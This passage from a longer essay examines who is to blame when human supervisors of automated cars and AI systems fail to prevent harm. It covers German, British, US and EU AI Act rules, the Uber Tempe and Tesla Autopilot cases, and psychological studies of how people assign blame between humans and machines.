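The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is the important one for the can-and-ought condition. A Level 2 driver has to notice the car's mistakes without help, the task people do worst on long watches, while a Level 3 driver mainly has to respond to a request to take over. The Volkswagen and the Tesla that drifted over the centre line in road tests were Level 2 cars, and so is any Tesla running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system.

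Mercedes-Benz and BMW both obtained German approval for Level 3 systems, but announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering them because of high costs and low demand. Few drivers therefore have a car in which the law allows them the easier supervising job.

### Germany: free to look away, but ready to take over

Germany added rules for Level 3 cars in 2017 to its Road Traffic Act, which the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes as the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). Under section 1a, a person who switches on an automated driving function is still the driver, even while the car steers itself. Section 1b allows this driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls, but only while remaining alert enough to take over. The driver must do so without delay in either of two situations:

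- The system asks the driver to take over.
- The driver recognises, or must recognise because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function as intended no longer hold.

The German Civil Code defines *unverzüglich* ("without delay") as without *culpable* delay. This definition builds the can clause into the duty, so a driver who takes over as quickly as anyone reasonably could has not breached it, even if the car crashes first.

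The second situation requires vigilance in Murray and Vargas's sense. Suppose Ingrid is reading in a Level 3 car on a motorway when thick smoke from a field fire drifts across the road. The car has not issued a takeover request, but the smoke is obvious, so she has to put the book down and drive. If a sensor instead fails without any obvious sign, she has no duty to take over until the car issues a request.

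Permission to read is in some tension with a duty to notice. Ingrid would notice smoke or a violent jolt, but she might easily miss that the lane markings had disappeared. The statute leaves the courts to decide how obvious something must be before a person lawfully reading a book should have noticed it.

The permission also applies only to cars covered by Section 1a, which must be able to detect when the driver needs to take over and signal this with "sufficient" time to spare. According to a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, someone who looks away from the road in a car with ordinary driver assistance can still be negligent, because such systems do not meet these technical requirements.

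Germany has allowed Level 4 cars, which have no driver, in approved areas since 2021. A person called the technical supervisor can switch off the automation and can approve unusual manoeuvres, such as one that would otherwise break a traffic rule. The supervisor does not have to watch the car constantly. The supervisor has a duty to approve a manoeuvre only when the car has displayed it, has supplied enough data to judge it, and can carry it out without endangering traffic. The supervisor must switch off the automation when the car signals that this is necessary. If the radio link fails, the car must bring itself to a safe stop.

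These rules sensibly limit the supervisor's duty to acting on what the car shows, and they require the car to cope when the supervisor cannot act. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or the company that runs it, must also make sure the supervisor's tasks get done. Lena, who had to watch a crane for ten hours without a break, had none of these protections.

### Britain: immunity until the transition period ends

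The UK Parliament went further in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A car passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that is safe only because someone is watching it does not legally count as self-driving, so in effect an authorised car cannot rely on human vigilance to make it safe.

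The person who sits at the controls of such a car without using them is called the *user-in-charge*. Under *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If Ingrid's car ran a red light in Britain while she was reading, she would not have committed a traffic offence. She also would not have to react to the smoke to keep her immunity, whereas in Germany she would have to take over.

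Her immunity can end after a *transition demand*, which is a demand from the car that she take control within a set time. The Secretary of State must impose requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
- the transition period is long enough for the person to prepare to take control and to take it;
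- the car goes on driving safely and legally during that period;
- the car gives a further alert when the period ends;
- the car deals safely with a person who has still not taken over.

This list resembles the five steps of an intervention. It requires the car to allow time for each step, but the Act does not specify how many seconds.

Ingrid usually loses her immunity once the period has ended. But if the car then fails to deal safely with her not responding, she remains immune for whatever that failure causes. Suppose she sleeps through the demand. If the car drives through a red light when it should have stopped safely, she is not liable for the red light. If it stops safely, but in a place where stopping is an offence, she may be liable for that offence.

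The immunity does not cover the driver's condition, so a user-in-charge can still be prosecuted for being drunk. This makes sense as a kind of tracing in advance, because someone who may have to take over in an hour has a duty now to stay fit to do so.

An "authorised self-driving entity" takes over responsibility for the driving and must ensure that the car continues to meet the standard of the self-driving test. For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators who have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The immunity applies only to authorised cars, so it does not protect a driver using Autopilot in Britain today.

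### The United States: still the driver

In the United States, traffic law is mostly state law, and a person who uses a Level 2 system remains the driver, with the usual duties to watch the road, keep to a safe speed and stop at red lights. Some states treat the automated system or its owner as the operator when a car drives itself completely, but those rules do not cover Level 2 systems.

A driver can learn the rule in one sentence, but it makes no allowance for how automation makes it harder to pay attention. If Ingrid read a book in a Level 2 car, she would breach her duty as soon as she started, and the car's six months of perfect driving would be no defence.

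Criminal and civil courts still ask whether she took reasonable care, so the rule does not make her liable for everything the car does. The 31 simulator drivers who ended up in the oncoming lane were watching the road and steered back quickly, so it would be hard to call them negligent. The American rule fits the can-and-ought condition quite well when a driver pays attention and the car fails suddenly, but less well when an ordinary driver's attention gradually fades while using a system that seldom needs it.

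### The EU AI Act: making oversight possible

Outside driving, the most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and they divide duties between providers, who develop these systems or have them developed, and deployers.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Each of these abilities corresponds to a step in the process from noticing a problem to stopping it.

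The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use.

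Neither article sets duties for the individual overseer. Those duties come from the employment contract and national law. The Act in effect makes organisations responsible for whether the overseer can fulfil them, which is the "can" part of the can-and-ought condition.

Mirjam, a hypothetical reviewer, checks the rankings made by a company's hiring software. She must review 400 a day, about a minute each, and her manager marks her down whenever she overrides one. The software ranks a good applicant last because it misreads a career break, and Mirjam approves the ranking. Her employer has given her neither real authority nor enough support, so its failure comes before hers. She would not have that excuse if she had enough time, training and authority but approved the ranking without looking at it.

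The duty concerning automation bias is weaker than it sounds, because people can be aware of the bias and still fall for it. Many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed knew of security problems with coding agents but still approved actions without close review. A provider could satisfy this part of Article 14 with a warning that changes nobody's behaviour, though the article as a whole would still require the provider to make effective oversight possible.

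For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Police and border work is exempt where the law considers this disproportionate. If both people confirm a false match, each might blame the other, like Anna and Ben with their magazines. But here either person alone could have prevented the harm by refusing, so each meets the can clause.

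None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The current dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

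Systems already in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also moved machinery to the group of products that EU law regulates mainly through sector-specific rules. Cars were already in that group. Articles 14 and 26 would therefore probably not protect Lena at her crane or Ingrid on the motorway, even after 2028.

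### Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez was the operator. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report:

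| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | The car, travelling at 44 mph, detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software kept changing its classification and did not predict her path correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised the danger, but delayed its response for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms |
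| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert and began to slow |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. To work out the last moment at which she could have stopped in time, let v be the car's speed, r the driver's reaction time and a the deceleration under hard braking. The driver must notice the danger at least this long before the impact:

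$$t = r + \frac{v}{2a}$$

At 44 mph (19.7 metres per second), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, t is about 2.9 seconds. By the time Vasquez looked up, it was too late to stop. She probably could have stopped if she had been watching and Herzberg was visible soon enough. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and the Tempe police calculated that she could have stopped more than 40 feet short.

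So the can clause excuses Vasquez for the last second but not for the five seconds before it. Her duty is also clear, since Uber had made her responsible for keeping watch and banned phone use at the wheel. The police found that her phone had been streaming a television talent show. On these facts, she closely resembles Ewa watching a film on the night shift. Vasquez said she was only listening to the show and had been looking at work messages. If so, she was still not watching the road, but part of the fault might lie with whatever led her to think she should read messages while driving.

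Her responsibility depends on her duty to watch, because the car's warning came too late for anyone to act on. The car gave it 0.2 seconds before impact, when it was less than four metres away. A user-in-charge in Britain who got the same warning would have been immune, because a user-in-charge has no duty to watch.

The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras that could show operators looking at their phones, but seldom checked the recordings. It also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Uber could have done better on each of these points and, as the developer and deployer, ought to have.

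In March 2019, the prosecutor Sheila Polk found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night. Applying both clauses of the can-and-ought condition to Vasquez requires answering the same question. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

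In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so Vasquez was convicted of creating a risk, not of causing Herzberg's death. This is like holding the helmsman responsible for leaving the wheel but not for the sinking. If the investigators were right that she could have prevented the death, the can-and-ought condition would have allowed a more serious verdict. But a plea bargain doesn't have to match the facts exactly. It spares both sides an uncertain trial, and in this case even what she was looking at was disputed.

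The decision not to prosecute Uber departs further from the can-and-ought condition. Criminal law generally holds a company liable through particular people whose conduct counts as the company's own, and prosecutors must prove their guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Weak supervision by many managers over many months is hard to prove this way. That is a practical reason not to prosecute, but it doesn't show that Uber was blameless. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

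### The red light in Gardena

Kevin Riad was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when it left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, on 29 December 2019. The car ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Journalists believed this was the first felony prosecution in the United States of a driver using a widely available Level 2 system.

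At a hearing in 2022, a Tesla engineer testified that sensors showed Riad had a hand on the steering wheel. The car's data showed that he had not braked in the six minutes before the crash. A police officer testified that signs warned drivers to slow down as the freeway ended.

Under the same assumptions as for Tempe, a driver at 74 mph has to start reacting about 3.9 seconds, or 128 metres, before the point where the car must stop. Riad had warning well before that from the signs and the end of the freeway. There is no public evidence that anything, such as a sudden illness, prevented him from braking, so he seems to meet the can clause. He clearly meets the ought clause, since every driver must stop at a red light.

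Riad's case differs from Vasquez's because his car did not malfunction in the ordinary sense. Autopilot did not respond to traffic lights in 2019, so stopping for them had always been Riad's job, whereas a driver whose car suddenly steers into the oncoming lane has to correct an unexpected failure. The strongest point in Riad's favour is that drivers may forget how little the car can do elsewhere after it has handled long stretches of freeway.

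No court gave that point a full hearing, because Riad pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. In June 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation. He had faced more than seven years in prison. The offence was vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, which in California requires more than ordinary inattention or a mistake in judgement.

The can-and-ought condition is consistent with the outcome but does not fully explain it. It is only a necessary condition for blame, so it does not distinguish a careless driver from a grossly negligent one. Because there was no trial, the case did not settle whether relying on Autopilot makes a driver's failure to brake more or less excusable.

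### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury has considered how far a manufacturer is liable when a driver is inattentive. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

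McGee could have prevented the crash by braking about 3.5 seconds before the impact or, much more simply, by leaving the phone on the floor until he had stopped. As the driver, he also had a duty to watch the road. He therefore meets both parts of the can-and-ought condition. Tesla added that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. If so, he contributed to the crash through an action as well as an omission.

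In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. The plaintiffs had argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. As Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* summarises it, the jury decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped to make drivers inattentive. The sum that Tesla owes has two parts:

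- $42.6 million to compensate Angulo and Benavides's estate. This is Tesla's 33 per cent share of total damages of about $129 million, since defendants in such cases in Florida generally pay only for their own share of the fault.
- $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish.

TechCrunch's *Tesla loses bid to overturn $243M Autopilot verdict* highlights that the jury ordered only Tesla to pay punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial, which helps explain this. The jury put twice as much of the fault on McGee as on Tesla, so the punitive damages don't mean that it thought Tesla was more blameworthy.

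Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. It argued that the verdict contradicted basic Florida law and that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). Bloom refused in February 2026. She held that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had largely repeated arguments she had already rejected.

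Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, where the case was still pending in November 2026. The company argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). A trade association supporting Tesla objects that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026).

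The association's objection is about the ought clause, since it assumes that Tesla had no duty to prevent McGee's recklessness. This has some appeal as a general rule, because a company that sells kitchen knives does not have to stop its customers from stabbing people. But the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had helped to create this danger by selling a system that encouraged drivers to look away and allowing them to use it on roads that did not suit it. Someone who creates a danger has a stronger duty to prevent the harm than a bystander does, even if the harm also requires another person's fault.

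Tesla's better argument concerns the can clause. To hold the company responsible for this crash, we must believe that a safer design or a clearer warning would have prevented it. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, McGee would have been driving without it when the phone fell, and he might still have reached for the phone. But he testified that he had trusted the car to brake for obstacles, so without that trust he might well have kept his eyes on the road. The jury evidently found this more plausible, though a formula for stopping distances can't settle the question.

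If the jury was right, then McGee and Tesla each could have prevented the death and each ought to have. Their case is easier than Two Buttons, where neither worker could have prevented the explosion alone. The can-and-ought condition allows both of them to be responsible, so it does not support the idea that McGee's recklessness cancels Tesla's fault. But it does not provide a way to divide responsibility. A jury in a damages case has to assign percentages because damages must be a specific amount, but nothing in either clause makes 33 per cent correct and 40 per cent wrong.

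### Liability without fault

The law departs most openly from the can-and-ought condition when it makes people pay for harms they could not have prevented. In Germany, the keeper of a car is liable for injuries the car causes in traffic, even if neither the keeper nor the driver did anything wrong. The law makes an exception for events such as natural disasters, but not for software faults. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* explains that the 2017 reform doubled the maximum liability for personal injury to €10 million when an automated driving function is involved. The driver, unlike the keeper, can escape liability by showing that he or she was not at fault.

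The parliament's research service justifies the keeper's liability on the ground that it protects victims. Someone injured by an automated car does not have to find out whether the driver, the software or a sensor failed, because the insurer pays and can argue with the manufacturer afterwards. This is consistent with the can-and-ought condition, which is a test of blame, since a keeper's insurer can pay for an accident without anyone blaming the keeper.

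Negligence law departs from the condition less openly. Courts usually judge people by what a reasonable person would have done, whatever their own abilities. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one. Lord Denning accepted that the learner was not morally at fault, but thought she should be legally liable because she was insured. By this reasoning, Farid, who needed three seconds to stop a machine when most operators needed two, might have to pay for the injury even though he could not have prevented it.

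Departures of this kind are harder to defend in criminal law, because insurance cannot cover a prison sentence or a criminal record. The British rules contain one such departure, since they require a user-in-charge who claims immunity in a criminal court to prove that the self-driving feature was on and, in most cases, that no transition period had ended. If Ingrid's car ran a red light and its records were lost, she might be unable to prove this, and a court could convict her of an offence she had no duty and no real chance to prevent.

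A likely justification is that the car normally records these facts, so an innocent user should have little trouble proving them. The Act partly ensures this. Each authorisation must make it possible to tell which feature is on at any moment, and the Secretary of State may require companies to collect and share data. But the companies will hold most of this data, and they may have their own reasons to want a court to find that the human was in control. The reversed burden is fair to Ingrid only if she can get the records as easily as the companies can.

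## How people assign blame when a human and a machine both fail

The jurors in the Benavides case had to assign each party a percentage of the fault, and the law gave them no formula. Psychologists study such judgements by describing a harm to volunteers and asking them to rate the people and machines involved. One influential account, Bertram Malle's Path Model of Blame, closely resembles the can-and-ought condition. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model links blame for an unintended harm to a person's obligation and capacity to prevent it. If people judge this way, they should blame a supervisor less when the supervisor had little chance of stopping the machine.

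### Two drivers and one pedestrian

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked 786 Americans on an online work platform about a car with two drivers. The main driver drives, and the second driver's job is to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver can be a human or a piece of software, which makes four kinds of car. Each participant read about one kind of car in two accidents:

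- In a *missed intervention*, the brakes fail and a man is walking ahead. The main driver could swerve into an empty lane but keeps straight on. The second driver could override this decision but does not, and the car kills the man.
- In a *bad intervention*, the man is in the other lane. The main driver correctly keeps straight on, but the second driver swerves and kills him.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so Awad and colleagues combined them.

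After a bad intervention, people blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. They gave humans who swerved 84 to 87 points and software that swerved 81 to 84, while drivers who had done nothing wrong got 16 to 22. After a missed intervention, when both drivers had failed, it mattered whether a driver was human:

| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
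| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Software | 78 | 53 |
| Software | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Software | Software | 68 | 69 |

In the two mixed cars, people gave the human about 20 points more blame than the software on average. Most of this gap comes from lower ratings for the software. A human who failed to correct software got 73 points, almost the same as one who failed to correct another human. But software that was driving got 57 points when the second driver was a human and 68 when the second driver was other software, although it behaved identically in both cases.

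The human second driver in this story meets both clauses of the can-and-ought condition, because intervening was his job and he had a working override. He decided not to use it, so the condition allows people to blame him heavily. The lower rating for the software is harder to justify, because his failure did not make the software's mistake smaller. A second study, with 779 participants, found a similar drop when half of them rated the manufacturer instead of the car.

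It is unclear how much more the general public blames the human than the machine. When Awad and Levine (2020) published the research with their colleagues, they added two studies that presented the missed intervention as a newspaper report. The human scored 10.7 points higher than the car or its maker among 375 online volunteers, but only 2.6 points higher in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

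### When the driver's attention has gone

Few real supervisors see a pedestrian and decide to do nothing. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) wrote more realistic stories about a driver called Robyn. Robyn's car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it encounters an unfamiliar situation and prompts Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn doesn't, and the car crashes.

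The researchers recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five versions, in which Robyn was either watching the road, looking for a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated how aware Robyn would be of the situation and how able to deal with it. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were, again from 0 to 100.

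Participants understood that distraction makes a driver less aware, and they rated less aware drivers as less able to take control. But their ratings of ability hardly affected their ratings of responsibility. In the researchers' statistical model, rating the driver's ability 50 points lower went with assigning only about 3.5 points less responsibility (0.07 points per point of ability, 99 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.23). Even at the top of that interval, the difference would be 11.5 points.

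In the model, the car scored about 65 points lower than Robyn, and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. Whether Robyn had chosen the distraction or drifted into thought made no significant difference.

Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should be no greater than the driver's ability to control the car. This is a stricter standard than the can clause, which excuses people who are unable to act but not everyone who finds acting harder. Someone could accept the can clause, think Robyn still had a reasonable chance of taking over, and hold Robyn fully responsible. The podcast and the news also do little to excuse Robyn, who chose to look away, like Ewa watching a film on the night shift.

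The daydreaming versions are better but not conclusive evidence that people ignore the can clause, because on Clarke's view a driver whose mind wanders can still have the capacity to pay attention and be to blame for not using it. In the most worrying version, Robyn was watching the road all along. Participants held this driver less responsible than the distracted ones, but the model showed no detectable shift of responsibility to the car or its maker. An attentive driver who gets a sudden request to take over may have too little time, as Paula and colleagues' simulator drivers did when their cars left the lane.

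The wording of the question allows another explanation. Beckers and colleagues asked how "responsible" each party was and deliberately let the word cover legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Some participants may have given Robyn a high rating because supervising the car was Robyn's job, without thinking Robyn deserved much blame.

People seem to apply the can clause when the obstacle is physical. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the car had no steering wheel, pedals or override button, and participants shifted responsibility from the person inside to the car or its manufacturer. Similarly, Buckwalter and Turri found that people blamed Walter more when depression made him miss an airport pickup than when a car accident did. People easily recognise a missing pedal as an excuse, but a lapse of attention looks like something the driver could have avoided by trying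 harder.

### How overseers judge themselves

The people who judged Robyn were outsiders, whereas Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked people who had just supervised a machine how responsible they felt. Their 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone. In each video, the drone got into a critical situation, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant should take charge. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

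An AI system had removed some of the actions as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine situations, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

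Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The number of actions from two upwards made no significant difference. Faas and colleagues report a test statistic of H = 98.87, from which a standard conversion gives the effect size:

$$\eta^2_H = \frac{H - k + 1}{n - k} = \frac{98.87 - 4 + 1}{274 - 4} \approx 0.36$$

Here k is the number of groups and n is the number of participants. The number of available actions accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in participants' ranks on the scale, which is a large effect.

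Judgements of the AI and its developer changed much less. According to the paper's abstract, neither changed, but the detailed results show a significant difference in judgements of the AI between participants with one action and those with six (H = 11.35), although the same conversion gives an effect of only about 3 per cent. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between groups. The overseers who felt less responsible therefore did not clearly shift responsibility to the AI or its developer.

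Participants' sense of responsibility followed the choice they seemed to have, not what that choice could achieve. Those who had no real choice felt less responsible, and they agreed less with a set of statements that included "I could have prevented the drone from crashing". This looks consistent with the can clause, but nobody in any group could have prevented the tenth crash. Participants with six actions were in the same position as Kemal, whose stop button was disconnected without his knowledge.

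Participants with only one action also made better decisions in the first nine situations, so those with more actions had crashed more drones through their own mistakes. Some of them may have had those crashes in mind when they answered.

People sometimes assign more responsibility to a human whose partner is a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, about a two-member team at a bank that makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Nothing in the story shows which member caused the mistake. Participants gave the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI rather than a human. The standardised effects ranged from small to fairly large (d = 0.24 to 0.71).

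The effect appeared even when participants imagined being the human. In the first study, they gave themselves 47.8 points when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was another human. Nyilasy and colleagues trace the effect to a belief that the AI has less autonomy. That belief might justify holding the AI less responsible, but it does not show that the human could have done more to prevent the mistake.

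### The radiologist who missed a bleed

In medicine, an AI system can strengthen or weaken the case against the person who uses it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues on two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in a patient's chest. The participants, 1,334 American adults according to 2 Minute Medicine, acted as jurors. The results for the brain bleed were:

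| What the jurors read about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and here is how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors had some reason to be harsher on a radiologist who overruled an AI that had correctly flagged a bleed. The flag showed the radiologist where to look again, which made the bleed easier to catch. A flag helps less when the AI often raises false alarms, because the radiologist has less reason to trust it.

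Bernstein suggests that jurors tend to think of AI as "magic", and that learning its error rate corrects this impression. This would explain why people forgive a radiologist for contradicting an AI once they know that it makes mistakes. It explains the fall from 50 to 33 per cent less convincingly, because a miss by an unreliable AI is weaker evidence that the bleed was hard to see. Jurors who learned the error rate may instead have been reminded that even careful readers miss some bleeds.

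*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 participants were told about a radiologist who missed an abnormality that the AI had found. Penn State reports that nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it twice. The second reading did not help the patient, but it was evidence of care, which is what the duty requires. Nobody yet knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026).

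AI advice may also change what people think a doctor ought to do. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient whose chemotherapy had harmed her. Participants rated the reasonableness of the doctor's choice of dose from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it:

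| Group | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| American public | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 |

Departing from standard care may have lowered the ratings of the doctor who rejected this advice, but the AI's recommendation also affected ratings. Americans rated a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice at 5.16, significantly above the 4.74 for one who gave it against the AI's advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found the same overall pattern in an earlier American experiment.

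### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while this human protects the reputation of the system and the organisations behind it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the operators at Chernobyl and to the operator in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. It also quotes Elish's explanation that a pilot can end up in this position because, if an autopilot has not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognises, only the pilot is left to have malfunctioned.

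Elish argues that people wrongly blame a human who had little control. The experiments by Awad and colleagues support only part of this idea. People blamed the software less when it shared the driving with a human, but they blamed the human no more than in a car with two human drivers. The human who shared the driving with the software also had full control, so the blame was not misplaced in Elish's sense.

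The Robyn case is a closer match, especially when Robyn was watching the road. Participants saw that distraction reduced a driver's ability, but they did not hold the manufacturer more responsible for it. The bank studies also fit, because people held the human more responsible than the story justified.

The radiologist case fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less well. Jurors were harshest on the radiologist when the AI had worked correctly and slightly more lenient when it had also failed, but a moral crumple zone should produce the opposite pattern. The drone overseers who had only one available action did not blame themselves either, though outsiders might still have blamed them.

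Nguyen and colleagues tested more directly how people reassign a machine's share of the blame. Their 199 mock jurors each judged two accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping or a loss of data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About a third assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

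Removing the AI from the list of parties to blame did not always shift its whole share to the company that deployed it. In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated the shift, some of its share moved to the user or the victim. Victims were not supervising anything, so the "crumple zone" effect, in which operators absorb the blame for a machine's failure, explains only part of the shift.

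Elish's term supports a complaint of unfairness only if there is evidence that the human lacked control. Vasquez took most of the legal blame for the crash in Tempe, but she probably could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. In her case, the complaint that Uber was treated too leniently is stronger than the claim that she was innocent.

### Did the human accept the risk?

Many of Beckers and colleagues' participants explained their ratings by saying that the driver had made a voluntary choice and a commitment. They argued that someone who buys or drives a partly automated car knows, or should know from the manual, that it may need help at any moment. On this view, Robyn is to blame because Robyn agreed to watch the road in return for the convenience of not steering, and assigning that blame is not a bias.

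This reply has some force, because promises and entrusted roles do create duties. A private driver can also turn the automation off, whereas Lena might lose her job if she refused to watch the crane. But accepting a risk to oneself is different from accepting responsibility for harm to others. A passenger who knows that a driverless car might crash has not thereby agreed to take responsibility for a pedestrian's death. Participants in Awad and colleagues' second study nevertheless gave about 33 points after a missed intervention to the passenger in a fully automated car, who had no way to intervene. Some of this may be due to how people use the scale, since they also gave 22 to 24 points to drivers in shared cars who had made no mistake.

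Like Lena, Robyn can commit to watching carefully but not to succeeding every time, and the commitment is weaker if she did not know how hard the task was. The participants may not have known how hard it was either, since 137 of the 250 people Beckers and colleagues recruited had never driven a partly automated car and 64 rarely did.

If people blame Robyn because they overestimate how easy it is to supervise a car, their judgement rests on a factual mistake, and its popularity is no evidence that Robyn deserves blame. If they know the facts and still blame Robyn, they disagree with Beckers and colleagues about what a driver owes to others, and a survey can't settle that disagreement. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by telling half the participants what researchers have found about attention and reaction times. Beckers and colleagues did not give their participants this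 information and leave open whether it would change anyone's mind.

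## Who is responsible when the operator could not have acted

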